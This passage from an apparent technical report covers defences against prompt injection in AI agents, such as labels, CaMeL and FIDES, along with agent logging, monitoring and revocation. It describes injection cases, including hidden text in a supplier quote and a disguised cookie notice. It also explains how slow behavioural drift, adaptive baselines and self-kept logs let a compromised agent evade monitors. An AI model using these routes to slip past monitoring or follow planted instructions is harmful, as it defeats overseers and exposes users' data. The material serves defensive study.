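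The drawbacks were clearer on a separate set of 112 professional tasks, where CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Developers also had to document the exact format of every tool's output, because the planner writes code to handle results it has not seen.

All the attacks that still succeeded passed from one agent to another. In one demonstration, a coordinating agent fetched job applicants' details from a database that contained a planted instruction, summarised them, and put the summary into its instruction to a notification agent. Because the notification agent treated the whole message as a trusted request, its planner added an email to an outside address. The procurement agent could cause the same problem by including a sentence from a quote in its request to the supplier-check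 agent.

Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore built multi-CaMeL, which sends instructions and data separately and keeps the labels on the data. Its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains tool output. No attack in their tests succeeded against it, and completion on the professional tasks fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

CaMeLoT, a system built by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the planner's program before any tool runs. It converts the program into a map of its possible paths and searches for one that breaks a rule, such as a path that sends a direct message to an untrusted recipient. If it finds one, it returns the offending steps so the planner can revise the program. It can also check rules about a whole task, for example that a security agent must close or escalate every ticket it opens. The map only approximates loops, so CaMeLoT sometimes rejects a safe program.

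### FIDES: labels inside the planning loop

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, lets the planner choose one action at a time, as an ordinary agent does. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the planner's context, FIDES replaces the data with a variable name. The planner might see the date of an email but only `#read_mail_0.body` in place of its text. It can pass the variable to another tool unread, or ask a second model, which has no tools, a question about the data. It can also open the variable, but its context then takes on the variable's labels, so FIDES blocks many later actions.

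The system can limit the second model's answer to yes or no. If the planner asks whether a quote includes delivery, a hostile supplier can cause a false answer, but a yes or no cannot contain an instruction. An organisation may decide to let such an answer influence an action even though it comes from untrusted text.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Attackers succeeded 152 times against the unprotected agent and 21 times when FIDES hid data but enforced no policies, because the planner could still open a variable and follow what it found. With policies, no attack succeeded. (AgentDojo's own scoring counted three, which the researchers reclassified after inspection.) The share of tasks completed without an attack fell in every environment:

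| Environment | No protection | Labels and policies, nothing hidden | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding data in variables lets the agent complete many of the tasks it fails with labels alone. The exception was the travel tasks, where the policies blocked little and GPT-4o handled the variables badly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

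The absence of successful attacks shows only that the enforcement works when the labels are right. AgentDojo has no labels of its own, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. An organisation can't label its data this way because it has no list of future attacks.

The confidentiality guarantee in FIDES is also limited, because it covers the data the agent passes on but not what someone can infer from the agent's behaviour. If the agent asks supplier 5102 for a discount only when a rival is cheaper, the supplier can guess from the request that a rival undercut it. Costa and colleagues consider a stricter guarantee impractical, because an agent that had read something confidential could then send almost nothing to outsiders.

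### When labels restrict too much

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an employee, Alex, who asks an agent to deal with his unanswered mail. Priya has sent him confidential sales figures, and Marco, who may not see them yet, has also written. Once the agent has read both emails, the permitted readers of any reply are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent cannot send Marco the figures by accident. But if this label of permitted readers covers the whole context, it also blocks a one-line reply to Marco that contains no figures.

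The laptop order has a similar problem even under CaMeL. The choice of supplier depends on all three prices, so under the strict rule only the agency may learn it, but the winner has to receive the order. Somebody must authorise disclosing the choice to the winner, and that approval should not cover any rival prices in the notes.

The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) says that variables reduce this spread of labels, but that the field still needs principled ways to relax the labels. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes two systems that instead track influence more finely. Agent-Sentry checks whether untrusted sources influenced the sensitive arguments of a tool call, and NeuroTaint follows labels through both language models and ordinary code.

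Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, reply that the usual comparison is unfair because it sets a protected agent with no human help against an unprotected one with no supervision. In practice, many products make the user approve consequential actions, and labels can show which approvals are unnecessary. In their AgentDojo tests with o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed an average of 48.2 approvals across all the tasks it completed. Labels reduced this to 32.4, and FIDES reduced it to 18.8, with similar completion rates.

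Prudentia extends FIDES by telling the planner about the labels and policies so that it can avoid refusals. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the agent that always asked for approval. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

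The experiments involved no real users. The figures are based on the assumption that people approve every legitimate action and stop every hostile one, but Yan's participants fell far short of that.

### When the task is to follow a document

Some tasks require the agent to take instructions from a document. In several of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocks most of the resulting payments and account changes, and Costa and colleagues say these failures are intended. They classify about a fifth of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, including seven of the 16 banking tasks, as needing untrusted data to choose actions. CaMeL has the same difficulty because its planner cannot write a program for instructions it hasn't read.

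Prudentia can ask the user to endorse a document, which marks it as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, the user answers one question instead of approving ten actions, but one mistaken answer removes the protection from all ten. If the officer endorsed the hostile quote after looking at the price table, the white text would also become trusted. A safer prompt would show the text as the model receives it, including anything invisible on the page. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of such prompts to future work.

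Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) argue in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that fewer tasks depend on untrusted data than it seems. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate ordinary software by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner cannot see the screen, so it writes branches in advance for what might happen, such as a cookie notice appearing or a click failing. Its programs averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and about five calls on AgentDojo.

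The approach works, but the agent completes fewer tasks and uses more tokens. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the screen, the protected system retained 57% of the unprotected agent's successes on the OSWorld benchmark when a task counted as complete if any of five attempts succeeded, and 28% when only one attempt was allowed. In tests with a smaller model, the CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. A FIDES version used 29.6 times as many because it sent the full history to the planner at every step. The FIDES version's completion rate was reportedly comparable, so the CaMeL design seems to use tokens much more efficiently for long tasks on a screen.

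### When hostile text corrupts a permitted action

Labels and fixed plans limit what an agent does, but a hostile document can still make the result wrong. The hidden passage in the procurement case could make the extracting model report a price of €9,000 instead of the €18,400 in the table. The program would then choose supplier 5311 and draft an order with a false total. Costa and colleagues describe an email that makes the agent write an empty summary. They don't count an attack that only changes text as successful if it affects neither the agent's actions nor the confidentiality of its data.

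Every supplier's price is untrusted text, so a policy that refused any order whose total came from untrusted text would refuse them all. The agency would do better to compare the extracted number with the price table, or show the officer the original line of the quote beside the draft.

Foerster and colleagues found a related weakness, which they call branch steering. Their planner routinely included a branch for dismissing cookie notices. When they disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, the agent clicked it and went to a site the attacker chose. The attack didn't change the plan, which already included the click. They tried checking the page's code and consulting a second model, but versions of the attack got past both defenses. CaMeL's usual policies are hard to apply here because the coordinates of a click don't show what it will do.

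The attacker is still more limited than before. He can push the agent towards a wrong branch or a wrong value, but he cannot make a price-comparison program open the contract archive.

### When data arrives without labels

Most organisations' files and emails carry no label for trust, but some of the missing information is easy to recover. The contract archive's permission lists already show who may read its files, and the mail server can mark messages from outside the agency as untrusted. Costa and colleagues infer the readers of an email from its sender and recipients, but acknowledge that someone may have shared it more widely. The inferred list would then be too short, and the monitor would block legitimate messages.

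Microsoft announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026) that its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, included FIDES as an experimental feature. In Microsoft's example, an attacker adds instructions to a public bug report, telling the agent to read a file of secrets and post it as a comment. The agent may read the file, but it can't post the secrets because they are labelled private and the tool for public comments accepts only public data.

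However, if a developer forgets to label a tool, the framework treats data from that tool as trusted and public. An unlabelled mail tool would return the hostile quote as trusted text, and the change of bank details would go through. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted would be safer, but would block more work until developers had labelled their tools. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should make untrusted the default.

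Labels also have to pass between programs. Microsoft's prototype sends them in a field that the Model Context Protocol reserves for extra information, and GitHub's tool server can supply them if the user turns the feature on. Microsoft offers an experimental gateway that adds labels for servers that supply none. For each tool, a developer has to describe the output format, write a function that assigns the labels, and write or select a policy.

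GitHub's coarse labels mark files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. This is a reasonable first guess, but an employee can paste text from a stranger into a private issue. Similarly, if the officer at the agency copies a paragraph from a supplier's email into her own memo, a system that labels documents by author will mark the paragraph as trusted. To prevent this, the mail program and the word processor would both have to preserve the label when she copies and pastes.

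## How quickly can a compromised agent be noticed and stopped?

Task policies and provenance labels prevent many harmful actions, but some will still go through. A supplier's paragraph can lose its label when an officer pastes it into her own memo, and a thief who has copied a token can call the supplier register from his own computer. The harm then depends largely on how long it takes for someone to notice that the agent's actions have changed and for every system the agent uses to stop accepting its credentials.

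### What a log entry should contain

Suppose the officer approved the draft order with two rivals' prices in its notes field, and supplier 5102 complains that a competitor knows what it offered. If the agency uses delegation and an enforcement point, an investigator might find this invented entry in the log:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-10-13T09:14:07Z",
  "request": "r-88213",
  "user": "officer-2071",
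  "agent": "procurement-agent",
  "task": "compare three laptop quotes and draft an order",
  "tool": "draft_order",
  "arguments": {
    "supplier": "5311",
    "total_eur": 18400,
    "notes": "5102 offered 19,150; 5207 offered 18,900"
  },
  "data_sources": ["quote-5102", "quote-5207", "quote-5311"],
  "decision": "allow, policy version 3"
}
```

If the agent worked inside the officer's session, the ordering system might have recorded only this:

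```json
{
  "time": "2026-10-13T09:14:07Z",
  "user": "officer-2071",
  "action": "draft_order",
  "order": "30977",
  "result": "saved"
}
```

The investigator learns from the first entry that the agent wrote the notes during a price comparison, after reading all three quotes. She can also search for other tasks in which an agent opened the quote from 5311. She can find the order and its notes from the second entry, but she can't tell whether the officer typed the notes, and she has no list of documents to check for hidden text.

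*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft that an IETF working group has since adopted under a new name, proposes a minimum set of fields for such logs. These include the agent, the user, the tool, the requested action, the decision, the time and a reference number, the risk assessment behind the decision, and any later revocation and its cause. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that this list omits the arguments of the call, such as the recipient of an email. If a log has only these fields, the officer's legitimate email to the agency's lawyers and a hijacked agent's email to an outside address could leave almost identical entries.

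In Zhao's worked example, an agent sends a document to an outside address after someone clicks "confirm" in its chat window. The agent's own software records the click, and the identity service has issued no permission for the message. The record therefore shows only that the chat window logged a confirmation under the user's account. The evidence is much stronger if the identity service records the approval, along with the recipient and a fingerprint of the attachment.

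A more detailed log makes an investigation easier but is riskier to keep. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log may contain personal data and details from tokens, so attackers will want to steal it. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) suggests storing hashes of arguments and outputs instead of the text. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. The investigator could use it to confirm that the notes field contained a sentence she already suspected, but not to recover a sentence she didn't know. Encrypting the text under a separate key seems more useful for fields such as recipients and notes.

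### Making the log hard to alter

An attacker who controls an agent may try to erase the evidence. According to *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), common tools for tracing agents offer little protection against this because they are meant for debugging and assume a cooperative operator.

A hash chain makes changes visible. In the version that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, each row of the log contains a sequence number and the hash of the row before it. If *eₙ* is the content of row *n* and *H* is the hash function, the row's own hash is

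*hₙ* = *H*(*hₙ*₋₁, *n*, *eₙ*)

Editing row 500 changes its hash, which then no longer matches the copy in row 501. An attacker with full control of the database could recalculate the hashes in every later row, so the operator also has to regularly send the latest hash to storage the attacker cannot rewrite.

In the *aiAuthZ* design, the system can delete personal data without breaking the hash chain, because the hashes cover fingerprints of the sensitive text and the decisions about it rather than the text itself. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted text but keeps the row, so an auditor can still check the chain and see that the system refused a certain call on a certain day.

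A hash-chained log doesn't reveal an action that nobody recorded. Zhao cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues in which the software running an agent kept such a log about itself. Checking the chain exposed none of the 28 omissions and false entries the researchers introduced, whereas a log kept outside that software exposed all 28. The agency should compare the agent's log with records that the agent cannot write, such as the mail server's list of deliveries.

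In another of Zhao's examples, the mail server lists four external messages from an account, but the agent's log has only three. The agent may have bypassed its own log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. If only the agent can use the account, a person can't have sent the fourth message, so the missing entry is a strong sign that something is wrong with the agent or its log.

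### Rules, baselines and a second model

A log helps stop an attack only if something checks it in time. The simplest check is a set of fixed rules over sequences of actions. For example, a rule could raise an alert if an agent reads a message from outside the agency and then opens more than ten contracts in the same task. Such rules are fast and easy to explain, but they catch only the patterns that somebody expected. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) describes tests in which agents' behaviour gradually changed although no single action broke a rule. The rules missed every change, but a measure of distance from earlier behaviour detected each one 9 to 258 steps after it began.

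That measure is a kind of statistical baseline. The monitor records how an agent normally behaves, for instance how many supplier records it reads in an hour, and calculates the mean *μ* and the standard deviation *σ*, which measures the usual spread around the mean. It raises an alert when the number falls outside

*μ* ± *kσ*

where a larger *k* gives fewer false alarms but misses more attacks. If the procurement agent reads 40 records an hour on average, with a standard deviation of 10, a limit at *k* = 3 allows 70. A thief who reads two records a second would pass that limit in about 35 seconds. A patient thief could add 20 reads an hour without reaching it in a typical hour, and would have 3,360 records after a week.

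*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) explains that the same agent can behave differently on the same task, so the monitor has to learn what is normal from repeated runs. This is much easier when the agent has a separate identity. If it shares an officer's account, its reads are mixed with hers, and a busy day for her may hide a theft or be mistaken for one.

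Agents also need individual baselines. If each of 50 agents sends 20 emails a day and one starts sending 120, the group average rises only from 20 to 22. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) list such hidden outliers as a threat in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, but they compiled the list with the help of generative AI and did not measure how often this happens. In a simulation, *Recursive Governance* (2026) used a separate threshold for each agent and flagged all seven agents whose behaviour had been altered, with no false alarms in that run. The altered agents exceeded their thresholds by factors of 3.3 to 8.3, so the test doesn't show how well the method detects small changes.

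A baseline also becomes outdated as the agent's work changes. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five agents that learned by asking each other questions. A fixed baseline kept raising alarms as the agents learned new facts. A baseline that used only the latest 200 steps avoided most of these alarms, but it could also adapt to an attack. When one agent's rate of planted answers rose over 10 steps, this moving baseline detected the change. When the agent took 800 steps to reach the same rate, the readings stayed mostly within the limits, and the other agents' accuracy settled at a lower level.

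Helm and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a moving baseline does no better than chance alarms once its window contains only data from after the change. They suspect that every monitor faces some version of this trade-off, but haven't proved it. An agency could at least run both a moving and a fixed baseline, and have a person approve any large change to the fixed one.

The remaining option is to have a second language model read the record. It can recognise a suspicious request in unfamiliar wording, which a fixed pattern would miss. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2026) compares this approach with rules and a simple behavioural check. Its prototype watches messages between three travel-planning agents and alerts a coordinator, which can isolate an agent or revoke its access.

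The test used 500 attacks and 500 harmless messages, all written by a language model. The attacks included planted instructions, attempts to extract data, misuse of tools, and 100 messages that contained or invited false statements. The two monitoring models, Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3 8B, were small enough to run on a laptop.

| Detector | Attacks detected | False alarms on harmless messages |
|---|---|---|
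| Four fixed rules | 26.0% | 10.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 83.8% | 11.4% |
| Gemma 4, rules and behavioural check | 83.8% | 16.8% |
| Qwen3 | 43.4% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3, rules and behavioural check | 55.2% | 11.6% |

With Gemma 4, the rules detected no further attacks and produced 27 more false alarms. With Qwen3, the rules and the behavioural check detected 59 more attacks but produced 47 more false alarms. Much of the difference between the two models came from the threshold for raising an alert. After Gosmar and Dahl adjusted Qwen3's threshold on half of the messages, its detection rate on the other half rose from 39.7% to 68.9%, and its false-alarm rate rose from 1.6% to 4.1%.

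The test is difficult for the rules because many of the harmless messages were deliberately written to include phrases that the rules look for. It may be easy for the models, since a language model may find it easier to classify text written by another language model than text written by a human attacker. Larger models might do better on both measures.

Almost all these messages stood alone, so the behavioural check had little behaviour to analyse. Gosmar and Dahl therefore tested both the check and the rules on 100 longer conversations, half of them hostile. The rules detected 23 of the 50 hostile conversations with no false alarms. The behavioural check detected 40, but it also flagged 25 of the 50 harmless ones because someone repeated a question for a legitimate reason. An office agent that checks an order's status every few minutes could cause the same false alarm.

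Gemma 4 was also slow, averaging 9.47 seconds per message on the laptop, whereas the rules took a small fraction of a millisecond. At Gemma 4's speed, checking 100,000 messages a day would take about eleven such laptops running around the clock. A compromised agent making two calls a second would make about 19 before the monitor finished reading the first. The agency could save time by using reliable rules for the clear cases and sending only the rest to the model.

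Attackers who can study a detector and adapt to it have defeated many detectors that did well in published tests.

### Why most alerts are false

Even a much better detector than Gosmar and Dahl's would produce mostly false alerts in an ordinary office, because hostile actions are rare. Suppose an organisation's agents carry out 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are hostile. The detector catches 95% of hostile actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

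- True alerts: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5
- False alerts: 0.01 × 99,990 = about 1,000

Fewer than one alert in a hundred is true. In general, if *b* is the share of actions that are hostile, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the probability that an alert is true is

*P* = *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

which here is about 0.94%. At five minutes per alert, the staff would need 84 hours to check one day's alerts, the work of ten or eleven people. If they fell behind, a true alert could wait in the queue for hours while the agent continued.

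A higher detection rate would hardly help, because catching all 10 hostile actions would add only half a true alert a day on average and leave the 1,000 false ones. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one harmless action in 10,500, for half of the alerts to be true. Gemma 4's false-alarm rate of 11.4% would mean about 11,400 false alerts a day, although ordinary office traffic should look less suspicious than the test messages.

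The organisation can instead examine fewer actions. Provenance labels might show that only 2,000 of the day's actions both followed untrusted text and could send data out or change a record. If all 10 hostile actions are among them, the same detector gives about 20 false alerts and 9 or 10 true ones, which a small team could check. But this approach would miss any attack that the labels failed to mark.

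Judging whole tasks instead of single actions can help too. If the 100,000 actions belong to 5,000 tasks of 20 actions each, about 910 harmless tasks a day contain at least one false alert, but only about 84 contain two or more. These figures assume that false alerts occur independently, but in practice they tend to cluster, because a legitimate task that is unusual looks unusual at every step. Waiting for a second alert also gives the attacker more time.

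### Expiry, revocation and shared signals

To stop a compromised agent, the security team has to make its tokens useless. A stolen token stops working when it expires, but a hijacked agent can renew its own tokens, so the identity service also has to refuse to issue it new ones.

Revocation cancels a token before it expires, but it works only if the systems that accept the token are notified. The supplier register can check a signed token without contacting the identity service. This is fast, but the register will keep accepting a revoked token until its expiry time. The register could instead check every call with the identity service, but this would add a delay and stop the agents' work whenever the identity service failed.

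With continuous access evaluation, the register instead rechecks a session when it receives new information about that session. The information needs a common format because the identity service, the register and the mail server may come from different companies. The OpenID Foundation approved three specifications for this purpose in September 2025. The Shared Signals Framework delivers security messages between systems. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines messages about sessions, and the third specification, RISC, covers changes to the security of accounts. According to the Foundation, before these standards a system that relied on another company's sign-in service could not receive security updates after the user signed in, and sessions often lasted days or weeks.

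Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, define the message types in CAEP. "Session revoked" ends a session, "credential change" reports that someone has replaced or cancelled a credential, and "risk level change" moves a user, device or session between low, medium and high risk. The profile applies to "human or robotic users", so it can cover agents. A simplified message to the supplier register might look like this:

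```json
{
  "iss": "agency-identity-service",
  "aud": "supplier-register",
  "sub_id": { "format": "opaque", "id": "procurement-agent-session-5512" },
  "events": {
    "session-revoked": {
      "event_timestamp": 1791882330,
      "initiating_entity": "policy",
      "reason_admin": { "en": "Bulk reading of supplier records" }
    }
  }
}
```

The identity service can send this message to every connected system at once, but each system has to act on it. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues would require systems to enforce a revocation "without undue delay", but it sets no limit in seconds. Systems would also have to stop using stored tokens and earlier decisions that are no longer valid.

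When an alert is doubtful, a weaker response can be appropriate. Kasselman and colleagues suggest that the recipient of the alert can reduce the agent's rights or check the policy again before allowing more access. For example, the mail server could let the agent keep reading the three quotes but hold its outgoing messages until someone examined the alert. This disrupts the officer's work less if the alert is false.

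Support for these standards is still developing. The OpenID Foundation's *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* (2025) reports that companies first tested their products against the final versions in October 2025. The Foundation is also preparing a profile to help products work together. In September 2026, after comments from reviewers, its working group agreed to revise the profile and restart the review. An agency that buys two products with CAEP support should therefore test whether a revocation in one ends the agent's session in the other.

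### How many harmful actions are possible?

If a compromised agent makes *r* calls a second, someone detects it after *t*ₔ seconds, and revocation takes another *t*ᵣ seconds to reach every system, the number of harmful actions is at most

*N* = *r* × (*t*ₔ + *t*ᵣ)

Detection time starts with the first harmful action and includes any time an alert spends in a queue. The table applies the bound to an agent, or a thief with its token, making two calls a second:

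| Situation | Calculation | Maximum harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen 60-minute token, no revocation | 2 × 3,600 | 7,200 |
| Detection after 5 minutes, revocation in 30 seconds | 2 × 330 | 660 |
| Stolen 5-minute token, no revocation | 2 × 300 | 600 |
| Detection after 5 minutes, revocation in 30 seconds, limit of one call every 10 seconds | 0.1 × 330 | 33 |

Stopping the agent after 5.5 minutes prevents about 91% of the actions that the 60-minute token would have allowed. The five-minute token allows a thief slightly fewer actions than that, even if nobody notices the theft. But a hijacked agent that keeps renewing its token can make another 7,200 calls every hour.

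The wait for a person to read an alert can be the longest delay. If the alert sits behind false ones for four hours, an agent making two calls a second can make 28,800 calls before anyone looks. In the Drift case, the tokens were revoked twelve days after the thieves' first known use of them. A rate limit limits the damage even if nobody notices the compromise, and an agent that compares three quotes rarely needs two calls a second. A thief with several tokens could exceed the limit unless it applies to the agent as a whole.

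The bound covers the number of calls, but not how much harm each call can do. A single query can export the whole supplier register, so the limit should also cover the number of records per call. Some actions can do harm even if the agent takes them only once. An email with the contract files takes less than a second to send, and revoking the agent's token five minutes later doesn't bring it back, so only a check before the action can prevent this kind of loss.

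An organisation can gain time to detect a compromised agent by delaying the effect of some actions. If the supplier register applies a change of bank details only after two days and notifies the supplier at its old address, the agency can cancel a fraudulent change before the next payment run. A mail server can hold an agent's external messages for ten minutes. The delay helps only if it is longer than detection takes, and some work is too urgent to delay.

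### Stopping the agent without stopping the officer

If the agent has been working in the officer's session, the security team has to end her session to stop it. If the agent also knows her password, the team has to change that too. This could lock her out of her mail and every other system in the middle of a tender. A team that expects most alerts to be false will hesitate to do this, which delays revocation.

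With a separate identity, the team can disable `procurement-agent` while the officer compares the quotes herself, so a false alarm inconveniences her but doesn't lose her a day's work. The team can therefore act on weaker evidence, or even let software suspend the agent automatically, and acting faster directly reduces *N*.

The team still has to choose how much to disable. If the agent serves a dozen officers, ending one officer's session leaves the other eleven people's work undisturbed. Ending that session is enough if the hostile text affected nothing else. If the agent saved the text in memory shared by all its sessions, the team has to stop the whole agent. The team also has to deal with tokens that other agents obtained through it. If the procurement agent had asked the supplier-check agent for help, the supplier-check agent could continue with its own token.

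Choosing the right automatic response depends on identifying the type of attack. With Gemma 4, Gosmar and Dahl's prototype detected 44 of 50 identity attacks but assigned only eight to the right category. It labelled most of the others as prompt injection. A coordinator that isolated agents after an injection but revoked credentials after an identity attack would often choose the wrong response. Until classification improves, it seems safer to isolate the agent and revoke its credentials in both cases.

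### Undoing the damage

After the agent is stopped, the agency has to deal with everything the agent did since the compromise began, which may have been long before the first alert. The investigator should copy the logs and the agent's memory before anyone restarts it. The data sources recorded in the logs can then be used to find every task in which an agent read the hostile quote, and every agent or document that received text from those tasks. If the agent used the officer's account, someone first has to work with the officer to separate her actions from the agent's.

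Several things then need repair:

- **Changed records.** The agency restores the supplier's old bank details and checks any payments since the change. It cannot simply reload last week's backup, because officers have made legitimate changes in the meantime.
- **Pending work.** Draft orders, scheduled messages and queued jobs can cause harm after the agent has stopped, so someone has to review or cancel them.
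- **Exposed credentials.** The agency replaces every password and key that the agent could read, including those in ordinary documents.
- **Planted text.** The hostile quote has to leave the mailbox and any memory or summary that contains its instructions. Otherwise the agent may read them again after it restarts.

The log should also record these repairs and the reasons for them, so that an auditor can see why the agent lost access on a particular day and who restored it.

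Disclosure is much harder to repair. The agency can warn suppliers 5102 and 5207 that a competitor has seen their prices, but it can't make supplier 5311 forget them. The agency may have to cancel the tender and ask all three suppliers for new quotes, but supplier 5311 would still know roughly what its rivals are willing to charge.

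## Which commercial and open systems do this today?

An agency can buy much of what it needs to disable its procurement agent without locking out the officer. Microsoft Entra Agent ID adds entries for AI agents to Entra ID, Microsoft's directory and sign-in service for organisations. Techzine's *Microsoft Entra eliminates identity risks posed by AI agents* reported a public preview in November 2025, and by June 2026 Microsoft described it as generally available.

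Some functions are taking longer to leave preview. In June, Microsoft said that administrators' ability to select agents' user accounts in an access policy was still a preview feature. In November, the tools for retiring inactive agents were also in preview, according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a website that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation. One of these tools notifies an agent's owners after 60 days without activity, disables the agent after 90 days and deletes it after 455.

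Microsoft charges per user for the product, so an agent that acts for a licensed employee needs no licence of its own. Access policies and risk detection require further licences, so an agency that buys only the basic product could give its agents identities but lack some of the controls that use them.

### Blueprints, identities and sponsors

Entra creates every agent identity from a template called a blueprint. In Microsoft's example, a company runs separate sales assistants for North America, South America, large customers, small businesses and startups. Each assistant has its own identity, but the identities all come from one blueprint, which records their publisher and shared permissions. An administrator can disable all the assistants, or withdraw a permission from all of them, in one step.

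An agent identity has no credentials. The blueprint holds them instead, as a stored secret, a certificate or a federated credential, which lets Entra accept proof from another identity system. Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* describes how an agent gets a token to act for a user. For the procurement agent and the supplier register, the exchange would work like this:

1. The agent's software presents the blueprint's credential and receives an exchange token for one particular agent identity.
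2. Under that identity, it sends Entra the exchange token together with the officer's own token.
3. Entra checks both and issues a new token for the register, with the officer as its subject and the agent as its actor.

This keeps credentials out of the individual agents' entries but concentrates them in the blueprint. Compass Security, a security testing firm, warns that stolen blueprint credentials may affect every agent identity under that blueprint. If the agency created its procurement agent and its payments agent from the same blueprint, one leaked secret could expose both. Separate blueprints for agents with very different rights would be safer, but administrators would have more blueprints to maintain.

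An agent can also have a sponsor, the person or group accountable for it. Microsoft distinguishes sponsors from owners, who control the technical settings. In the procurement case, the head of purchasing might be the sponsor and an IT engineer the owner. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* reports that sponsors can disable an agent but need an owner or administrator to turn it back on. The head of purchasing could therefore stop a suspicious agent without waiting for the engineer.

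Some systems accept only user accounts. For these, an administrator can give the agent a second account, which Entra marks as belonging to an AI agent and links to that agent's identity. The account can have a mailbox and a calendar and can join chats. An old ordering system could then record the agent's account instead of the officer's. This is better than letting the agent sign in as her, but the log would no longer show which officer the agent was working for. In May 2026, Microsoft still offered agents with their own user identities through a preview programme.

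### Do access policies cover an agent that acts for a user?

Conditional Access is Entra's system of if-then rules for issuing tokens. For example, the agency could require multifactor authentication, such as a password and a prompt on a phone, before anyone opens the supplier register. According to Microsoft, Entra applies the rules when it issues or refreshes a token, not at each tool call.

Microsoft's descriptions of how these rules apply to agents seem to conflict. *Secure agentic AI for your frontier transformation* (2026) describes the rules as extending existing user policies to agents that work on a user's behalf, and the June documentation lists a policy template for such agents. But *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* records a later clarification that policies aimed at agent identities do not apply when an agent acts for a user.

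According to Microsoft's setup guide, an administrator assigns this kind of policy to users and groups, because the user is the subject of the token. When the procurement agent exchanges the officer's token, Entra checks the rules that apply to her. The template therefore covers requests made through agents, but it sets conditions for the officer and none for the agent itself.

The policy has to name a different party for each way an agent can sign in:

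| How the agent signs in | Subject of the token | Who the policy must name | Controls in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the officer | The officer | The officer or her group | The usual controls for users, such as multifactor authentication and device checks |
| As itself | The agent identity | The agent identity or its blueprint | Blocking |
| Through its own user account | The agent's user account | Agents' user accounts (preview) | Blocking, plus device and network checks on managed cloud PCs |

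Most of the usual controls are unavailable when an agent signs in as itself, because it cannot answer a prompt on a phone. It's also easy to leave agents' user accounts uncovered, since neither a policy for "all users" nor a policy for agent identities includes them. An agency that uses all three arrangements needs a policy for each.

Suppose Entra's risk detection rates `procurement-agent` as high risk after the agent reads the hostile quote. Microsoft's template for blocking high-risk agent identities would stop the agent from running a nightly report under its own identity, but according to the documentation, it would not stop the agent from getting tokens on the officer's behalf. A policy that barred the officer from the register would stop the agent, but would presumably also stop her from using the register herself.

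The checks on the officer don't reveal much about the agent either. Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities* explains that a network location rule checks where the user signs in, not where the agent runs. If the officer is at her desk in the agency, a hijacked agent on a cloud server passes that check.

A separate identity still lets an administrator disable the agent or withdraw its permissions without changing the officer's account, and block users from signing in to the agent's application. For agents that act for users, isolation in Entra therefore depends mainly on narrow permissions and the ability to disable the agent. Microsoft describes acting on behalf of a user as the most common pattern, so an agency that relied on policies aimed at agent identities would leave its most common kind of agent uncovered.

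According to Microsoft, only some systems support continuous access evaluation, and only for specific events, so disabling the agent may not cancel the tokens it already holds. If the register accepts an API key, the request bypasses Entra and none of these policies apply.

### What an investigator can see

Graeber, in *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, tested what Entra records when an agent acts for a user. Graeber's article appears on the website of Red Canary, a security company. In his scenario, an agent used his account to send an email with the subject "Here is your invoice" to an outside address. He then reconstructed the event from three logs:

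| Log | What it contributed |
|---|---|
| Mailbox activity | The user, the agent's identifier, the recipient and the subject line |
| Calls to Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data | The exact request and the network address it came from |
| Sign-ins | The agent's name, its blueprint and its permissions |

The mailbox log already recorded both the user and the agent, which it would not have done if the agent had been impersonating the user. But the network address it recorded belonged to Microsoft, so Graeber needed the Graph log to find the real one. No field directly records that the agent was acting for a user. Graeber inferred this from two values in the sign-in log, one showing that the application was an agent and the other that the subject was not. An investigator who doesn't know what this combination means could misread the event.

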